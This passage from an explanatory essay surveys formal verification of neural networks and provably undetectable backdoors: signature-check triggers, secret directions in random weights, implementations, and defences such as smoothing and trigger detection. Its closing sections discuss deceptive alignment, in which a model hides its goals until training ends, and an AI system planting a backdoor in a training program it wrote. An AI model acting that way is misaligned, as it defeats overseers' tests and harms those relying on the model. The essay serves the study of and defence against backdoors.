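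Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for another tool and one for the winner. ACT reported all 200 transformer questions as proved, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer test contains hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors, even though its developers had an AI system write it in two months. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor who relies on a proof should check whether a second verifier gives the same result.

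The largest complete language models verified in this work are still small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies the output of BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and the next token predicted by GPT-2 (124 million), but only for small neighbourhoods around given texts. The open-weight models in the Lazarus attack had up to 31 billion parameters, 250 times as many as GPT-2.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) work on one layer at a time because verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model. They prove a limit on how far an interpretable stand-in for part of a layer, such as a sparse autoencoder, can differ from the original. But they build the set of possible inputs to each layer from recorded activations instead of deriving it from the input text. They plan to combine the layers into a proof about the whole model but haven't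 done so yet.

### Stating the domain and the property

The main objection is that a proof holds only for the domain and the property that someone wrote down, and faster verifiers would not change that. The proof that $h_3$ is dead for inputs up to 0.9 is correct, but it doesn't protect a user whose inputs go up to 1.

An engineer can sometimes solve this by forcing inputs to stay within the domain the proof assumes. If a line of code reduces every input above 0.9 to 0.9, the network never receives (1, 1), but it also outputs 0.9 instead of 1 at (1, 0). Alternatively, the engineer can delete $h_3$, which removes the response in the corner. The proof guarantees that this deletion changes nothing for inputs up to 0.9. Pruning a neuron because it was inactive on every observed input offers no such guarantee. The engineer can make either change without knowing why $h_3$ was there, although deleting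 it would be a mistake if the response in the corner was intended.

A proof also covers only one network. Most verifiers analyze networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs backdoors triggered by the computing environment instead of the input. If memory faults may alter the weights, the verifier must also check every possible set of weights. Wurm proves that this makes the problem very hard even for networks without ReLU neurons.

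For an aircraft, the input domain can be five ranges of physical quantities. For a language model, the domain of every possible text is too large to check one by one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, which allows about $10^{4814}$ full-length texts. A verifier instead replaces the tokens with continuous ranges of the numbers that represent them. Ranges wide enough to include every token also include many combinations of numbers that no text produces. If a neuron fires only on those combinations, the verifier can't prove it dead, even though no text makes it fire.

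A narrower domain, such as all rewordings of one sentence, is hard to define. Ladner and Althoff take each word's synonyms and form the smallest region without dents or holes that contains their representations. With five choices for each of 20 words, this covers about 95 trillion sentences and all the points between them. The region omits rewordings with a different structure, and synonyms don't always preserve the meaning. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token after 21% of single-word replacements. In those cases, no one can prove that the prediction never changes, and it isn't obvious that it should have stayed the same.

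One test in the competition concerns medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence. The winner proved 418 statements and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model.

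The property to be proved is often the bigger problem. It is simple to specify that the next token is never a particular one, but harder to specify that an agent never leaks a password, because there are many ways to leak one. An agent also writes its commands one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a 100-token command would have to follow 100 runs of the model. A more modest use, suggested with the sentence test, is to have a small verified network screen requests before they reach a larger model. An assessor could then prove properties of the filter, but would still have to test the model behind it.

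## Backdoors that no affordable test or inspection can find

Faster computers may let a verifier finish a check that runs out of time today, but they are unlikely to expose backdoors that an attacker builds using cryptography. In 2022, four computer scientists proved that such backdoors exist for certain models, under assumptions that cryptographers already rely on.

### Infeasible computations and digital signatures

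A computation is infeasible if it is possible in principle but would take far longer than anyone can wait. For example, a key of 256 binary digits has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so a billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need more than $10^{51}$ years on average to guess it. A real attacker would look for a shortcut, so cryptographers use problems for which researchers have long searched for shortcuts without finding any. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, so cryptographers' proofs usually assume that some problem is hard.

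The proofs describe what happens as keys get longer. For a key of $n$ digits, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. A proof in these terms shows that a long enough key is safe, but not how long it has to be.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer computes the signature of a message with a secret signing key, and anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Phones use signatures to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The phone contains the verification key but not the signing key, so someone who takes it apart learns nothing that would help them forge an update.

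### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to turn refusals into approvals later by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It trains an altered model $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

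The definition of undetectability is a game between this planter and a tester. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives $\tilde h$ or a model $h$ from the honest training procedure, and the tester has to say which it is. If $A(h) = 1$ means that tester $A$ judges $h$ to be altered, the backdoor is undetectable when every efficient tester satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \text{a negligible probability}$$

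If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only query the model, while in the white-box version it also gets every weight. Both versions compare the model with those from one particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models from one procedure might be detectable among those from another.

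### A signature check inside the network

The black-box construction works for any model $h$ whose input is long enough. The planter treats the input as three parts: a bit $y$ that encodes an answer, $n$ bits $\sigma$ with room for a signature, and the rest, $w$. The altered model is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

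To use the backdoor, the key holder chooses $y$, signs $(w, y)$, and writes $y$ and the signature into the input. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits.

The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds a difference without the signing key has forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a difference, however the tester chooses inputs. Srivastava's general bound for adaptive testers was weak because users encounter triggers without a pattern as rarely as testers do. With a signature, the key holder can produce as many triggers as they like, but finding one without the key remains infeasible.

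The neuron $g$ in the earlier example was also hidden from queries, but a tester could read its trigger, (0.417, 0.283), from the weights. The signature network's weights, like the phone, contain only the verification key. Neither a tester who fully understands the check nor a formal verifier can produce an input that passes it, because that would require forging a signature. Recordings of the backdoor in use don't help either, because old signatures can't be used to sign new inputs.

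A tester who reads the weights can see that the check exists. It is a block of calculations beside the original model, followed by a switch that replaces the answer, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. In a simple version, the neuron that reports a valid signature stays at zero on every input the tester can find. It would therefore appear on a list of silent neurons, and clamping it at zero would disable the backdoor. They also write one signature scheme as a four-layer network that looks more like an ordinary one, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies networks that someone has deliberately scrambled.

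Fine-tuning may leave the check intact, as it does other silent neurons. The 2022 paper also shows how to make a whole network immune to gradient descent. The planter runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. The proof uses neurons that output only 0 or 1. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it learns nothing and have reason to be suspicious.

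### A backdoor in the random weights

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, trained with a method called random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer of cosine neurons:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The procedure draws the other numbers at random and never changes them. Each list $g_i$ normally consists of independent draws from a bell curve.

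The planter chooses a secret list of numbers $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by a number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, the cosine of a tenth of a turn is 0.81, and after a further 3.5 turns it is −0.81. Reversing every cosine's sign also reverses the sign of the weighted sum, which flips the answer. The proof assumes that the original sum was not too close to zero.

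The lists $g_i$ fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $s$, which is why researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A tester who knows $s$ can see the layers immediately, but any other tester has to find the right direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has inputs.

The proof that this is infeasible works by reduction. Suppose an efficient tester could recognise the altered models. Someone with lists of unknown origin could use them as the $g_i$, train the output weights honestly, and give the result to the tester. The tester's answer would show whether the lists were layered. Earlier work showed that an efficient way to decide this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on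 the belief that no such algorithm exists.

The company tampers only with the random numbers, so the model could still contain the backdoor even if the company used exactly the data and training program that the bank specified. But the key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version and apply the difference to any other input.

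In a similar construction, the model averages the outputs of a layer of random ReLU neurons and compares the result with a threshold. The planter makes the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction. Moving an input in that direction raises the average above the threshold.

| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any, if the input is long enough | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons |
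| What the tester may have | Queries only | All weights and the training data | All weights and the training data |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network of points is hard |
| Effect of the key | Sets the answer | Reverses the answer | Turns a "no" into a "yes" |
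| Can an observer copy the trick? | No | Yes | Yes |

Both white-box constructions leave the hidden layer untrained, whereas developers of modern image and language models normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept, but they also conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That conclusion is broader than what they prove for testers who have the weights.

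### What programmers have built

The 2022 paper came without code. For the master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), van Harskamp built four backdoors based on the paper. Two add a signature check to TinyBERT, a small language model that scores how similar two sentences are. The version with RSA, a common signature scheme, runs the check as ordinary program code. Its trigger is a 256-character string at the end of the input. No tester could guess that string, but a person reading the input would surely notice it.

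The other TinyBERT version disguises the check as network layers. It took 3.2 seconds on a batch of sentence pairs that the original model processed in 0.5 seconds. The formal definition of black-box undetectability covers only a model's answers, so a tester who measures running time might detect a backdoor that meets the definition. Van Harskamp expects the delay to matter less in larger models. This version also relies on an unusual hash function, made from network layers, to condense the message before signing. If two messages have the same hash, one signature fits both, so the version's security depends on such pairs being hard to construct. Van Harskamp found inputs for which it was easy and excluded them. He tested for other such weaknesses but did not prove that there are none.

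His random-Fourier-feature model decides whether a point lies inside a circle. The backdoor lowered its accuracy from 99.4% to 99.3%, and adding the key to the inputs lowered it to 6.6%. But the inputs have only two dimensions, so a tester could find the secret direction by trying all directions. The ReLU model was only 55% accurate even without a backdoor, and random noise reduced the backdoored model's accuracy more than the key did. The thesis reports accuracy and running time but no attempt to detect any of the four backdoors.

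Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main model had 64 inputs, 1,200 cosine neurons and a key that changed 10 of the inputs. The model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 86.9% of the answers, while a random fake key flipped 48.9%. The real key didn't flip every answer because the program let $g_i \cdot s$ differ from its target by up to about 0.1. With a limit of 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of the answers.

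Three of their tests checked the weights for irregularities, and three compared the models' outputs. None found a significant difference. The researchers repeated one weight test and one output test across ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and keys that changed up to 40 of them, and again found no significant difference. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they compared two clean models and found no difference. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor. Running them on a deliberately crude backdoor would have been more informative.

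None of the six tests searches for the secret direction, as a determined tester would. Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that keys of this size are cryptographically secure. They did not test the backdoor against testers who adapt their queries, further training of the model, or noise added to its inputs. They note that someone who logs inputs might notice the same change recurring. Their work is good evidence that an ordinary programmer can build the backdoor with standard Python libraries, but the evidence that nobody can find it still comes from the proof.

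### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. It uses a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds two numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x + u$, compute $y - u$, and add the results. All three steps involve random-looking inputs, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets $x + y$ wrong when asked directly.

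The example network shows how this works for a model. Its output should be $x_1 - x_2$, but at (1, 1) it gives 4. A user who knows that the correct function is linear can query two other points on a line through (1, 1), such as (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The outputs are −0.4 and −0.2. The user can then extend the line by the same step to get the correct value at (1, 1), which is 0, without learning that $h_3$ exists.

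The proven method chooses the two points so that each, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the domain, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small part of the domain rarely affects them. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

Extending a line also magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ for a model with $n$ input variables, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 variables and a tolerance of 0.1, the model must be accurate to within 0.000005. The attacker can still choose the answer within the tolerance. A refined version removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

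Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials and give another for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. These methods work only if the suspect model is accurate on average, which a user can check with random samples. The correct answers must also have a known mathematical form, which a user may have to take on trust. No such form is known for recognising a face or answering a question, so the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work for real models.

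Smoothing asks for less. The user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs, which must lie between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed model $\bar h$ satisfies

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

for any model whatsoever, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove. An input change one tenth the size of $\sigma$ can therefore move the output by at most 0.38. More noise blocks larger triggers but also blurs the correct answers, so the method suits tasks where the right answer changes slowly with the input.

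An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger, or protect a signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Averaging the model's outputs over that neighbourhood then still gives a wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

A client who orders the training can also control the random numbers. The client can supply them, demand proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. This rules out both the layered weights and an added signature check if the trainer also gives a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program. But producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The client also has to know which program to ask for, so the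 method suits someone renting computing power better than someone buying expertise or downloading a finished model.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An input that activates a backdoor guarded by a signature check gives the defender a valid signature, which no earlier test could supply. Someone watching the right neuron will see it fire. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) examine when a defender can detect a backdoor as the triggering input arrives.

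In their game, the attacker first picks a function $f$ from a known class. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker picks an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. The two functions must differ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

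The random trigger is essential, because an attacker who saw it before choosing $f$ could make the backdoor undetectable. Suppose every function in the class returns "yes" for exactly one input. The attacker could choose an $f$ that returns "yes" only for the trigger, and an $f^*$ that returns "yes" only for some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that returns "yes" for one random input, along with another random input for which it returns "no", and could not tell which function it was.

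With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender collects a small sample of the suspect function's own answers, predicts from them what the answer to the current input should be, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender raises the alarm. This works because a small sample rarely includes any altered inputs. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the proof gives an error rate of about 1.5% at most.

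When the defender has realistic computing time, a defence of this kind exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling are possible, no such defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker can scramble a circuit that gives random-looking answers, along with a copy that has the answer at the trigger reversed. A defender given the trigger and either complete scrambled circuit can't tell whether the circuit's answer at the trigger has been reversed.

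Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, only about one in a million reaches any given answer that comes after 20 tests. A change that affects few inputs must therefore involve an unusually long path in the original tree or the altered one. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the tests. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant over whole regions, but it is not known whether a practical one exists for large neural networks.

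### Planted backdoors and behaviour that arises in training

The backdoors in these proofs are deliberately designed to be hidden, but many researchers worry more about hidden behaviour that nobody designed. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's experiments, separates models that someone has deliberately poisoned from models that realise they are being trained and hide their real goals. The second possibility, called deceptive alignment, partly motivated Christiano and colleagues' work. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, argues that current training methods improve a model's average behaviour but give no good guarantee about the worst case. A model that could tell whether it was in training might behave badly only afterwards, much as a backdoored model behaves badly only when its trigger appears.

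*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the 2024 work began, acknowledges that the theorems are informative only as far as the analogy holds. The analogy is weakest for backdoors that depend on a secret key. Behaviour triggered by a valid signature would practically never appear without someone who can sign, and nothing in ordinary training would favour it. Hidden behaviour that arises without an attacker can cause harm only if its trigger occurs in use, for instance as a sign that training is over. Testers can try to imitate such conditions or sample from real traffic, but neither method would help them find a backdoor that requires a signature.

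Such behaviour may still be hard to find. A network can be hard to understand even if nobody scrambled it, and none of these theorems guarantees that a tester will recognise behaviour that nobody tried to hide. Experiments with planted backdoors are only a partial guide, because a response that researchers train into a model directly may work differently inside it from a strategy that developed without anyone planting it.

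The theorems matter most when the supplier is untrusted. They show that black-box tests cannot be guaranteed to expose every backdoor a supplier could plant, and that for some training methods even inspecting the weights is not enough. A developer who controlled the data, the program and the random numbers has much less reason to worry about a hidden signature check. The developer would have more reason to worry if an AI system wrote the training program, because the system could plant a backdoor itself.
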